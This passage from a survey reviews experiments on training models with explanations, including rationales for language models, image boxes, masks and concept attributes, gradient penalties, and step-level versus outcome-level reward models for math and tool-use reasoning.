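Large language models made written rationales easier to obtain. In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues introduced distilling step by step, in which a small model learns to produce the label and, as a separate task, a rationale written by a much larger model. After training, the small model can predict labels without generating rationales. With this method, an eighth of the e-SNLI training set was enough to beat ordinary fine-tuning on the whole set, a data ratio of at least 8. The rationales also brought in knowledge from the larger model, so this ratio doesn't measure how much data human explanations would save.

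The more common approach trains the model to write the rationale before its answer. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2025) tested this on 18 datasets. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 20,000 examples per dataset, either with labels alone or with labels and GPT-3.5 rationales, and kept only rationales that led to the right answer. Adding rationales lowered accuracy on 11 datasets. It raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of math problems, including 51 points on GSM8K (grade-school math). On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9 points, or by 5 after the researchers tuned both versions.

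Rationales helped most on harder tasks, where the label-only model did badly, and this pattern held for other models and rationale writers. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 errors that appeared only after training on rationales. In 57% of them the model's reasoning was illogical, in 18% it missed the point, and in 23% it only restated the question. Simple tasks such as classifying sentiment or topic may need little reasoning, and writing a rationale gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

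They also replaced the rationales on three datasets with meaningless text of the same length, and accuracy returned to the label-only level, so the harm came from the content of the rationales. This control did not include the math problems, so it doesn't show how much of the 40-point gains came from better learning rather than extra computation.

Newer models show a similar trade-off on a different kind of task. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) fine-tuned four models that read both images and text to judge whether an image is persuasive. When the researchers asked the versions trained only on labels to write a rationale before answering, average accuracy across the classes fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points. Training on rationales was useful mainly for teaching models to explain their judgments, and those models remained competitive with the label-only models that answered directly.

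### Tests under distribution shift

Highlights and explanations look more valuable when the test data differ from the training data. *ER-Test* (2022) studied methods that push a language model to rely on the words people highlight. Across two tasks and six datasets, these methods had little effect on ordinary test accuracy but could give large gains under distribution shift. The distribution-shift tests used unfamiliar datasets, inputs altered slightly to change the correct answer, and cases designed to check particular skills. Even a limited number of highlighted examples could improve the results.

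In 2023, Ludan and colleagues trained models on data in which an irrelevant feature predicted the label, then tested them on data where it no longer did. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to write explanations for its answers made it more robust to this change than fine-tuning on labels alone, by 15.4 points on e-SNLI but only 1.2 points on a test of common sense. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) also trained models on data with strong spurious cues and tested them on data without them. Its method of training on the given reasons outperformed training on labels alone on three datasets and at every training-set size, and it also outperformed a gradient penalty.

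These results fit the theory that a finer label can separate two rules that agree on the training data. But Hase and Bansal found an exception. In one version of their artificial task, the pair of integers that determined the label always agreed with a second, irrelevant pair during training. Explanations that named only the relevant pair did not make the model prefer it, and accuracy was about 75%. Nothing available to the model indicated that the extra numbers in the explanations identified the integers to count.

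The theory assumes the learner already interprets labels correctly, but this model had to learn what they mean from the training data. With a gradient penalty, the developer builds the meaning into the training objective, which may be why such methods can succeed under distribution shift. A model that can already read explanations might also avoid this problem.

### Whether pretraining has reduced the benefit

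Zaidan and colleagues' SVM started with no knowledge of English, so a highlight on "enchanting" gave it new information. A pretrained language model has already learned that the word is favorable. Hase and Bansal argue that explanations will add less as models store more knowledge. They also expect an opposite trend, because better language models can interpret explanations that earlier ones could not. Ludan and colleagues' results support the second trend, since larger models gained more robustness from explanations.

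On ordinary test data, highlights added 3.7 points for the SVM at 1,600 reviews, but 0.4 to 3.1 points for BERT. The smaller gains may be due to the larger training sets in the BERT experiments, which had between about 32,000 and 569,000 examples, since highlights should matter less when labels are plentiful. The tasks also differ. Carton and colleagues note that opinions are often scattered throughout a review, whereas the answer to a reading question may depend on a few sentences.

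Pretraining has probably reduced how much highlights help on familiar tasks such as judging film reviews, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of the task and the amount of data. A direct test would repeat the 2007 learning curves with a pretrained model, starting from a few dozen reviews, and include film reviews written in an unfamiliar style.

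## Experiments with boxes, masks and attributes on images

A highlighted word such as "enchanting" means much the same thing in every film review, but a pixel means nothing by itself. A box around a bird shows the learner where the evidence is, but the learner still has to work out which patterns inside the box matter. Besides boxes, annotators can draw masks, which follow an object's outline, or name attributes, such as "striped." Researchers have used these labels in three main ways:

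- They give the learner the annotation as privileged information.
- They penalize the model during training if its output depends on pixels outside the marked region.
- They make the model predict the annotation first, such as the color of the bird's wings, and then infer the label from that prediction.

### Boxes and attributes as privileged information

*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) compared an ordinary SVM with two methods that use privileged information. SVM+ uses it to estimate how hard each example is. Margin Transfer, the paper's own method, trains one SVM on the privileged information and measures how far each example lies on the correct side of that SVM's boundary. It then trains a second SVM, on the images alone, to reach that distance instead of the usual margin of 1. Examples that the first SVM misclassifies therefore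 have little influence on the second.

The training sets had 100 to 160 images per class, and the researchers repeated each comparison on 20 random splits. For each kind of information, the table shows whichever of the two methods did better on average.

| Privileged information | Task | Method | Average gain over ordinary SVM | Comparisons with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 attributes | 45 pairs of animals | Margin Transfer | 0.35 points | 32 of 45 |
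| Boxes | 17 kinds of snake | SVM+ | 1.3 points | 14 of 17 |
| Boxes | 6 kinds of ball | SVM+ | 1.7 points | 5 of 6 |
| Text descriptions | 9 pairs of categories | Margin Transfer | 0.03 points | 5 of 9 |

These gains reduce the data needed only slightly. On a learning curve with an exponent of 0.35 and no floor, adding the attributes helps about as much as adding 6% more images, and adding the snake boxes about as much as adding 13% more. A program predicted the attribute values from the images, so the attribute result doesn't show how much careful human labels would help.

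The largest gain was for rugby balls, where boxes raised accuracy from 76.1% to 82.9%. An SVM given only the boxed region scored 71.1%, so the gain did not come from imitating a more accurate classifier.

Text had the opposite pattern. SVMs given the descriptions as input scored between 83% and nearly 100%, but the descriptions did not help the image classifiers. Sharmanska and colleagues explain that the text made some of the tasks too easy. If the privileged information were the label itself, a classifier using it would be perfect, but the information would add nothing to training data that already includes the labels.

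They also tested the kind of comment that Vapnik's theory favors, a judgment of how difficult each example is. Crowd workers ranked animal photographs from easiest to hardest, and Margin Transfer used the rankings directly. Accuracy rose for 18 of 28 pairs of animals, but the average gain was only 0.1 points. People found small or partly hidden animals hard to recognize, and these judgments often correlated weakly with what was hard for the image classifier.

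### Outlines and attributes as reasons

Donahue and Grauman (2011), in *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition*, adapted Zaidan and colleagues' contrast examples to images. Annotators outlined the regions that most influenced their choice of label. The contrast example was the same image without the visual features inside the outline, and the classifier was trained to be less confident about it than about the original.

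They first tested this on 15 types of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. For 13 types, outlines gave better results than every alternative, including training on the outlined regions alone. For kitchens, average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.120 to 0.140. But for eight of the types, the result differed from that of training on labels alone by less than 0.003.

A second task was to predict whether users of a rating website had found the person in a photograph attractive. Guessing would score 50%.

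| Training labels | Men, 25 per class | Men, 100 per class | Women, 25 per class | Women, 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 52.6% | 54.9% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Labels and researchers' outlines | 55.4% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 57.1% |
| Labels and crowd workers' outlines | 53.7% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 56.6% |

For men, 25 photographs per class with the researchers' outlines gave slightly higher accuracy than 100 without outlines, which suggests a data ratio above 4. But both accuracies are close to chance, and the crowd workers' outlines barely reduced the data needed at 100 photographs. Donahue and Grauman suggest that one person's tastes are easier to learn because they are more consistent than those of 104 workers.

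Annotators could also explain a judgment by naming attributes. With 15 photographs per class, a single list of three attributes for the whole "unattractive" category raised accuracy by 3.5 points for men and 3.9 for women. Choosing attributes separately for each photograph raised it by 3.3 points for men and lowered it by 0.5 for women. Stating a reason once may therefore be enough if it applies to a whole category.

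### The gradient penalty and decoy digits

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a gradient penalty that many later studies use as a comparison. The network minimizes

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where n runs over images, d over pixels and k over classes. The value yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. Aₙ_d is 1 if the annotator marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant. The first term measures wrong answers, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term is large if a small change to an irrelevant pixel would change the predicted log probabilities. Ross and colleagues did not require large gradients on relevant pixels, because a network that is already confident may respond little to a small change anywhere.

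They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a decoy, a gray patch of 4 × 4 pixels in a random corner. In the training images, the patch's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 3 had a patch of shade 180 and every 7 had a patch of shade 80. In the test images, the shade was random.

Suppose a network relies on the patch, and the gradient inside the brackets is 0.01 at each of the patch's 16 pixels. With λ₁ = 1,000, the setting used for most of the experiments, this image adds 1,000 × 16 × 0.01² = 1.6 to the loss. A network that ignores the patch and gives the correct digit a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 from the first term. Training therefore favors the network that ignores the patch, even though the patch predicts the training label perfectly.

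The network scored 96% on test images when trained on ordinary digits. When trained on decoy digits with labels alone, it scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. The network could not learn from more decoy training images that the patches' shade is the wrong cue, so the ratio of images needed without the marks to images needed with them could be infinite.

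The experiment's setup favors the penalty, because the researchers knew exactly where the decoy was and could have painted over it instead. λ₁ is also hard to choose if the validation images contain the same decoy, because a model that relies on it can still score well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss have similar magnitudes.

They measured a data saving on a simpler task with images of 5 × 5 pixels. Each training image satisfied both of two rules or neither: the four corners have the same color, and three pixels in the top row have different colors. The network normally learned the corner rule and needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy. With every pixel except the corners marked as irrelevant, it needed fewer than 100, a data ratio of about 100. Marking only the corners as irrelevant forced the network to learn the top-row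 rule and lowered accuracy on small training sets. The top-row rule may be harder to learn because the three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while the corners can match in only four.

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, however, the penalty rarely improved on training with labels alone. The paper suggests that the gradients of the two loss terms can point in opposite directions. Its own method alternates between training the network on the labels and training an added layer on the explanations. In the second step, the network processes each image with everything outside the explanation masked, and the added layer learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the masked image.

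In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell cartoon foxes from cats by head shape, then tested them on plain triangles and circles to check whether they had learned the intended rule.

| Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Alternating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

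Fifty explained images gave higher accuracy than 500 labeled ones, so at that accuracy, explanations reduced the number of images needed by more than a factor of 10. The explanations in this test marked exactly the part of the head that determined the class, which is more precise than a box around the whole animal.

### A few coarse boxes

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested boxes on ordinary photographs. They used attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the model's score for a class. Their Energy loss rewards the model for increasing the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

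Energy loss = −(positive attribution inside the box)/(all positive attribution)

On the VOC dataset of everyday objects, boxes on 25 images (1% of the training set) raised this share by up to 23 percentage points, while classification performance fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images had almost the same effect as boxes on all of them.

The boxes could also be imprecise. Enlarging them by up to 50% made little difference with the Energy loss, because the model could still use any pixels inside the box. An alternative loss pushed the model to spread its attribution evenly over the box, and its results became much worse as the boxes grew.

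These figures show that a few boxes can change which parts of an image a model relies on, but not that the model needs fewer labels. On the ordinary test images, Rao and colleagues generally found a trade-off between attribution inside the boxes and classification performance, although some models improved on both. The background helps classification if it also predicts the object in the test images.

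In the Waterbirds-100 training set, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test set, both kinds of bird are equally likely to appear on either background, so the background no longer helps to identify the bird. With boxes on a random 1% of the training images, overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2%. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

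The researchers then reversed the task and had the model classify the background, using the region outside each box. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. A developer can therefore use the same images and boxes to teach either rule, depending on which region they mark as relevant.

### The right region and the wrong feature

An experiment on medical images provides evidence against judging a model by which parts of an image most affect its output. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one X-ray view, either front to back or back to front, while most of those in the test set came from the other view. The pneumonia cases had boxes around the affected areas.

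Besides the gradient penalty, they tested two methods that use the boxes differently. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalizes it outside the box. ActDiff trains the network to produce similar internal features for the full image and for a version with the pixels outside the box shuffled. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Overlap is the area shared by the box and the most influential pixels, divided by the total area they cover together.

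| Method | AUC, view linked to disease | Overlap, view linked to disease | AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

ActDiff performed best after the shift, although its overlap was slightly lower than that of training with labels alone. GradMask had the highest overlap but performed no better than guessing. ActDiff also reduced performance when the view was not linked to the disease.

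A second experiment, on enlarged hearts, used data in which the disease was correlated with one of two hospitals. ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but training on masked images gave the highest AUC, 0.77 against 0.70 for labels alone, with no consistent improvement in overlap. Viviano and colleagues therefore doubt that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence the output, can show whether a network will generalize. Better overlap did accompany better generalization on artificial images of crosses, where the spurious cue was a separate shape in a corner.

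One explanation is that the spurious cue can be inside the box. The X-ray view changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, so a network could infer the view from the lungs alone and predict pneumonia from that. Its predictions would be right about 90% of the time in training but only about 10% of the time on the test images. A penalty on pixels outside the box would have no effect on this rule, because the rule uses the wrong feature within the right region.

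The saliency maps may also be inaccurate. Rao and colleagues note that common attribution methods often fail to reflect what a model uses, so poor overlap does not prove that the network relied on the wrong region. Viviano and colleagues used fairly small datasets and large shifts, and they chose settings using validation images with the same shift as the test images. A developer who doesn't know what will change couldn't do this, so the reported improvements in AUC may be larger than that developer would get.

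### Predicting attributes before the label

Attributes can distinguish features that occupy the same place. A box around a knee joint doesn't show whether the evidence is a bone spur or the brightness of the image, but the attribute "bone spur" does. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of such attributes, called concepts, from the image and then predicts the final label from them alone.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested three versions of the model. The independent version trains the two parts separately, using the true concepts to train the second. The sequential version trains the second part on the concepts the first part predicts. The joint version trains both parts together.

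One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays labeled with ten concepts that radiologists use for grading. The sequential model needed about 25% of the data to match a standard network trained on all of it, a data ratio of about 4. The other task was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs labeled with 112 attributes such as wing color. The joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard network on small training sets but less accurate on the full one.

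| Model, full training set | Arthritis grading error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The network in the last row learned to predict the concepts but could also use the rest of the image for its answer, so its results separate the value of the concept labels from the effect of the bottleneck. It did better than the standard network on both tasks, which means the bird attributes were useful even though it didn't help to force every prediction through them.

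The data saving may have been larger for knees partly because the knee concepts add information about each X-ray beyond its grade. Two patients with the same grade can have different bone spurs, for example. For the birds, Koh and colleagues replaced noisy labels with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species had the same attributes. Those attributes show which species resemble each other, but they add nothing about a particular photograph once its species is known.

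Koh and colleagues also analyzed a linear model with d input features and k concepts. As the number of examples grows, the independent bottleneck's error above the best possible, divided by the standard model's, is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²)/(σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the noise in the final label and σ_C² is the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and concepts with a tenth of the label's noise, the ratio is 0.1. Since this excess error falls in proportion to 1/n, the data ratio is about 10. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, it falls to about 2. The formula favors a short list of concepts that annotators can judge more reliably than the label itself.

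Concepts also helped under distribution shift. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network had an error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each attribute, so a black wing appears against many backgrounds even if each species appears against only one. The researchers don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to have the same effect.

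### Pretrained vision-language models

Recent vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can use the same kinds of supervision. *FOCUS* (2026) adds a term to the usual training loss to encourage attention to the boxed regions. It then uses reinforcement learning to improve the boxes the model draws, because the attention term doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. *GridVQA-X* (2026) adjusts a similar loss to produce two models for testing explanation methods, one that relies on the intended features and one that exploits planted shortcuts.

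In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether boxes improve answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on 7,765 questions and answers about medical images. One version was trained only on the answers. Two others were also trained to draw boxes, one with the boxes shuffled between examples and the other with the correct boxes. The scores below are for SLAKE, a set of radiology questions.

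| Training data | Accuracy, closed questions | Recall, open questions | Overlap of drawn boxes with correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 77.1% | 80.0% | No usable boxes |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 79.7% | 80.3% | 0.02 |
| Answers and correct boxes | 78.4% | 83.0% | 0.36 |

Training on correct boxes taught the model to locate organs but did not clearly improve its answers. Two answers-only training runs with different random seeds scored 80.1% and 83.0%, so chance could account for all the differences in the answer scores. The model learned to draw boxes and to answer questions as largely separate skills, much as the network trained on e-SNLI learned to write explanations without classifying any better. The test questions resembled the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether boxes would help after a distribution shift.

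Chen and colleagues also tested four stronger models on images cropped to a correct box. Accuracy on closed questions fell for all four, from 84.8% to 66.8% for GPT-5.5, probably because the crop removed the surrounding anatomy. *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks* (2026) found that supplying boxes raised accuracy from 73% to 84% for models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. Neither experiment measured whether boxes reduce the number of training labels needed, but together the results suggest that a box's usefulness depends on how much of the information needed to answer lies outside it.

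Pretrained models may also replace the annotators. *Learning to Look* (2025) uses masks generated by a vision-language model on the decoy digits, and *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that such models are rapidly removing the need for human masks. Labeling the locations of familiar objects could then take almost no human work. This approach is less promising for medical images, because Chen and colleagues found that none of the existing models they tested located organs well. The best model's boxes had an overlap of 0.24 with the correct ones, compared with 0.10 for a box always drawn in the center of the image.

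## Experiments comparing step labels with outcome labels in reasoning

In theory, step labels can save anything from almost no data to an exponential amount, so the actual saving has to be measured in experiments. Most of these experiments use mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and people or models can judge the steps. Researchers train reward models on the labels and use them in two ways. In selection, a language model writes many solutions to a problem and the reward model picks one, which leaves the language model unchanged. In training, researchers use the rewards to update the language model. A reward model can work well for one use but not the other, and most published comparisons concern selection.

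### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of step labels and outcome labels, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems the model answered wrong, and reasoning error, the share of right-answer solutions in which human raters found at least one wrong step. In one such solution, the model correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number, which happened to give the right total for two days.

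For outcome supervision, the researchers first prompted the model with five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They trained it on the solutions with the right final answer, then repeated the sampling and training. For process supervision, they instead trained the model on the dataset's human-written solutions. At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected the answer.

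| Training of the language model | Selection of the answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcomes | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome labels produced nearly as many correct final answers as step labels. The gap in the first two rows is about 16 of the 1,319 test problems. Both methods used the same training problems, so the data ratio for final answers is close to 1. Outcome supervision needed only one to four tokens of human text per problem, compared with hundreds for the written solutions.

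The human solutions made more difference to the reasoning. The exact error rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed and there were only 200 solutions per model. The first two reasoning error rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both raters found it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough, so the rate is lower with human solutions under both counts.

The last two rows hold the language model fixed and change only the reward model. The process reward model used 9,856 human step labels on 1,560 solutions. The outcome reward model used automatic labels on 96 solutions for each of 7,118 problems, or about 683,000 solutions. Their results were nearly the same. However, the process reward model started from the parameters of the outcome reward model, so it had learned from both kinds of label, and the comparison doesn't show that one step-labeled solution is worth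 438 outcome-labeled ones.

Uesato and colleagues called outcome supervision the label-efficient choice, but Lightman and colleagues later summarized the Uesato study as showing that process supervision gets similar results with less data. The two groups probably measured data differently, Lightman and colleagues by the number of labeled solutions and Uesato and colleagues by the amount of human text per problem.

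The outcome reward model also learned something about whether individual steps were correct, although it was trained to predict at every step only whether the whole solution ended in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer. They caution that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

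They used both reward models in training too. Starting from the model trained on human solutions, they compared final-answer error when the model wrote a single solution and nothing selected among alternatives:

| Further training | Final-answer error, single solution |
|---|---|
| None | 41.1% |
| Final-answer check | 35.0% |
| Process reward model | 34.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 31.2% |

The process reward model, which was trained on step labels, did no better than the outcome reward model here. But the two procedures were not matched, because the outcome reward model selected from 96 whole solutions and the process reward model from 96 candidates for each step.

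Training against the outcome reward model also reduced reasoning errors in a model that had never seen the human solutions. Its reasoning error was 5.5%, compared with 12.4% after training directly on final answers, with the same kind of selection in both cases. A reward model that has learned to judge steps from outcome labels can therefore provide much of the benefit of human step supervision.

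None of these results clearly carried over to harder problems. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems, every model had a final-answer error rate of 60% to 70%, with no visible relation to the kind of supervision.

### Human step labels on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. They built their reward models from GPT-4 and released their 800,000 step labels, which covered solutions to 12,000 MATH problems, as PRM800K. They used the reward models only to select among generated solutions. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, while the outcome reward model was only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process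 reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The two reward models learned from different solutions, so the nine-point gap doesn't measure the value of step labels. The outcome reward model trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large as the process reward model's. The researchers picked the process reward model's solutions for being instructive, mostly showing annotators ones that the current version of that model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong.

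This selection also kept the outcome reward model from being trained on the same data. Only 14% of the step-labeled solutions ended in a right answer, so most of their outcome labels would have been "incorrect." Mixing in random solutions did not improve the outcome reward model. One difference between the training sets favors outcome labels and the other favors step labels, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

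### The same solutions with different labels

To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with models pretrained on roughly 200 times less computation. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model stood in for the annotators. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labeled the same solutions in three ways:

- The large model judged each step up to the first mistake.
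- The large model gave one verdict on the whole solution, "correct" only if it accepted every step.
- A program checked the final answer.

Each resulting reward model selected from 500 solutions per test problem. Step labels gave the best results at every training size, and training on the large model's verdicts worked better than training on the final-answer check.

The comparison between the first two kinds of label is the cleanest in this literature because the solutions and the judge are the same, so the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues attribute the benefit to credit assignment. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so labeling one more solution as wrong gives the reward model little information.

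They give no data ratio for these curves, but conclude that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. That would put the ratio well above 1 and fit the earlier results on GSM8K. Human step labels might save less data, because a model's judgments may be more consistent than human annotators' and easier for a similar model to learn.

The two kinds of outcome label differ because some solutions reach the right answer through wrong steps. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions end in the right answer and 4 of those contain a mistake. The final-answer check marks all 40 as correct, so a tenth of its positive examples train the reward model to accept bad reasoning. The large model would reject those 4 if it detected the mistakes. Comparing step labels with final-answer checks therefore combines the effect of locating the mistake with the effect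 of judging the whole solution more accurately.

Lightman and colleagues consider outcome labels from the large model the fairer baseline, because they think MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. A developer who has only an answer key would still face the larger gap between step labels and outcome labels. The test itself is biased against step labels, because it grades the selected solution by its final answer, so a reward model gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution that ends correctly.

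They also measured how much it helps to choose which solutions to label. They trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. Of the solutions they then labeled, 80% were the highest-scoring with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. They estimate that choosing solutions this way made step labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

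Both sides of that comparison use step labels, so the figure does not measure the advantage of step labels over outcome labels. It is also a rough estimate from the slopes of fitted lines. The largest selected set did slightly worse than its line predicted, possibly because taking 200 solutions from a pool of 1,000 left too little variety.

### Tool use

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared step and outcome labels on tasks that require a model to chain several tools, such as a web search followed by a calculation in Python. Its benchmark has 485 such tasks. For training data, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, attempted separate tasks while GPT-4o checked each step and rewrote the ones it judged wrong. The process reward model was trained on 14,932 pairs, each containing an original step and its correction, both following the same earlier steps. The outcome reward model was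 trained on 11,654 pairs of whole attempts, one original and one corrected.

Each reward model then selected one of 30 attempts at every benchmark task. With the full training set, the process reward model picked a correct answer 42.7% of the time and the outcome reward model 23.9%. When a fine-tuned version of Llama made the attempts, the process reward model reached 60.3%, about 11 points above the outcome reward model.

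Nath and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward model on 10%, 25% and 50% of the data, and the process reward model was more accurate at every size. Even with all the data, the outcome reward model did not reach the process reward model's final accuracy. The data ratio at that accuracy is therefore above 1, but how far above depends on how the outcome reward model's accuracy would have changed with more data. The process reward model's advantage was largest on the 62 tasks that needed nine to twelve tool calls, which fits the idea that locating a mistake is more useful in a longer attempt.

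The result depends heavily on how the step scores become one score for the whole attempt:

| Score for the whole attempt | Correct selections, fine-tuned model's attempts |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
| Average | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
| Product | 23.1% |

Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, would have made the process reward model lose to the outcome reward model by about 26 points. Using the highest score worked best, which is strange because it ignores every step the reward model scored low. Nath and colleagues point out that a model using tools can recover from a bad step, so the other methods penalize successful attempts. The highest-scoring step also tended to come late, and a late step's score can reflect everything before it, so it may work much like a score for the whole attempt. If so, the benefit came less from judging each step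 at selection time than from training on pairs that differ in a single step.

Finer labels were not always better. When Nath and colleagues separately labeled the model's thought, its choice of tool and the input it gave the tool at each step, accuracy fell to between 45.7% and 49.5%, no better than with the outcome reward model. They suggest that such detailed labels are noisier and leave the model less freedom to learn what makes a step good.

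The outcome reward model was also at a disadvantage because all the attempts that GPT-4o had corrected were labeled incorrect in its training data, even if the original attempt had reached the right answer. Training it on checked answers might have narrowed the gap.

### Estimating step labels from final answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to get step labels from an answer key, with no human judgment of steps. They label a step as follows:

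1. Cut the solution off after that step.
2. Have another language model, the completer, finish it eight times.
3. Check the eight final answers.
4. Label the step good if at least one of them is right.

A softer version labels each step with the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The method replaces human work with computation, and a ten-step solution needs 80 extra continuations.

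These labels measure whether the completer can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. If a step is wrong but the completer corrects the mistake in 10% of its attempts, the step has a 34% chance of being labeled "good" with 4 continuations and an 81% chance with 16. A correct step can also be labeled "bad". On a problem so hard that only 10% of continuations from a correct step succeed, all 4 continuations will fail 66% of the time.

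Wang and colleagues compared the labels with their own judgments of 160 steps from GSM8K. With 4 continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the labels matched their judgments. Accuracy declined as they added continuations. They attribute this to wrong steps that still led to the right answer. The labels were also less accurate when the completer had not trained on the questions, so the method may do worse on new problems than this check suggests.

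The experiments tested selection and training separately. Both reward models learned from the same sampled solutions and answer key, so any difference between them comes from the extra continuations.

| Use of the reward model | Test | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting from 256 solutions, LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Selecting from 256 solutions, LLaMA2-70B | MATH | 40.4% | 44.5% |
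| Training Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Training Mistral-7B | MATH | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The process reward model outperformed the outcome reward model in both selection and training. In selection, it was about 4 points ahead when both reward models had only 10,000 training examples. The training gains are among the few direct signs that step rewards improve the language model itself, and a second model, LLaMA2-7B, showed similar gains. For Mistral-7B, which scored 77.9% and 28.6% before any reinforcement learning, the gains from step rewards were modest compared with what outcome rewards had already achieved.

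Developers also can't count on adding the gain from training with a process reward model to the gain from selecting solutions with it. Training with step rewards improved Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH problems, but the process reward model was then no better than a majority vote at selecting among them. Selecting with it gave 41.1% accuracy, against 42.3% for the vote and 41.3% for the outcome reward model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model had become too strong for the original reward model to supervise.

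This suggests that human step labels may be unnecessary. The sampled labels worked better than PRM800K's human labels for selecting answers on MATH, but the comparison was uneven because the sampled dataset was four times as large and its solutions came from models like the ones tested, while PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

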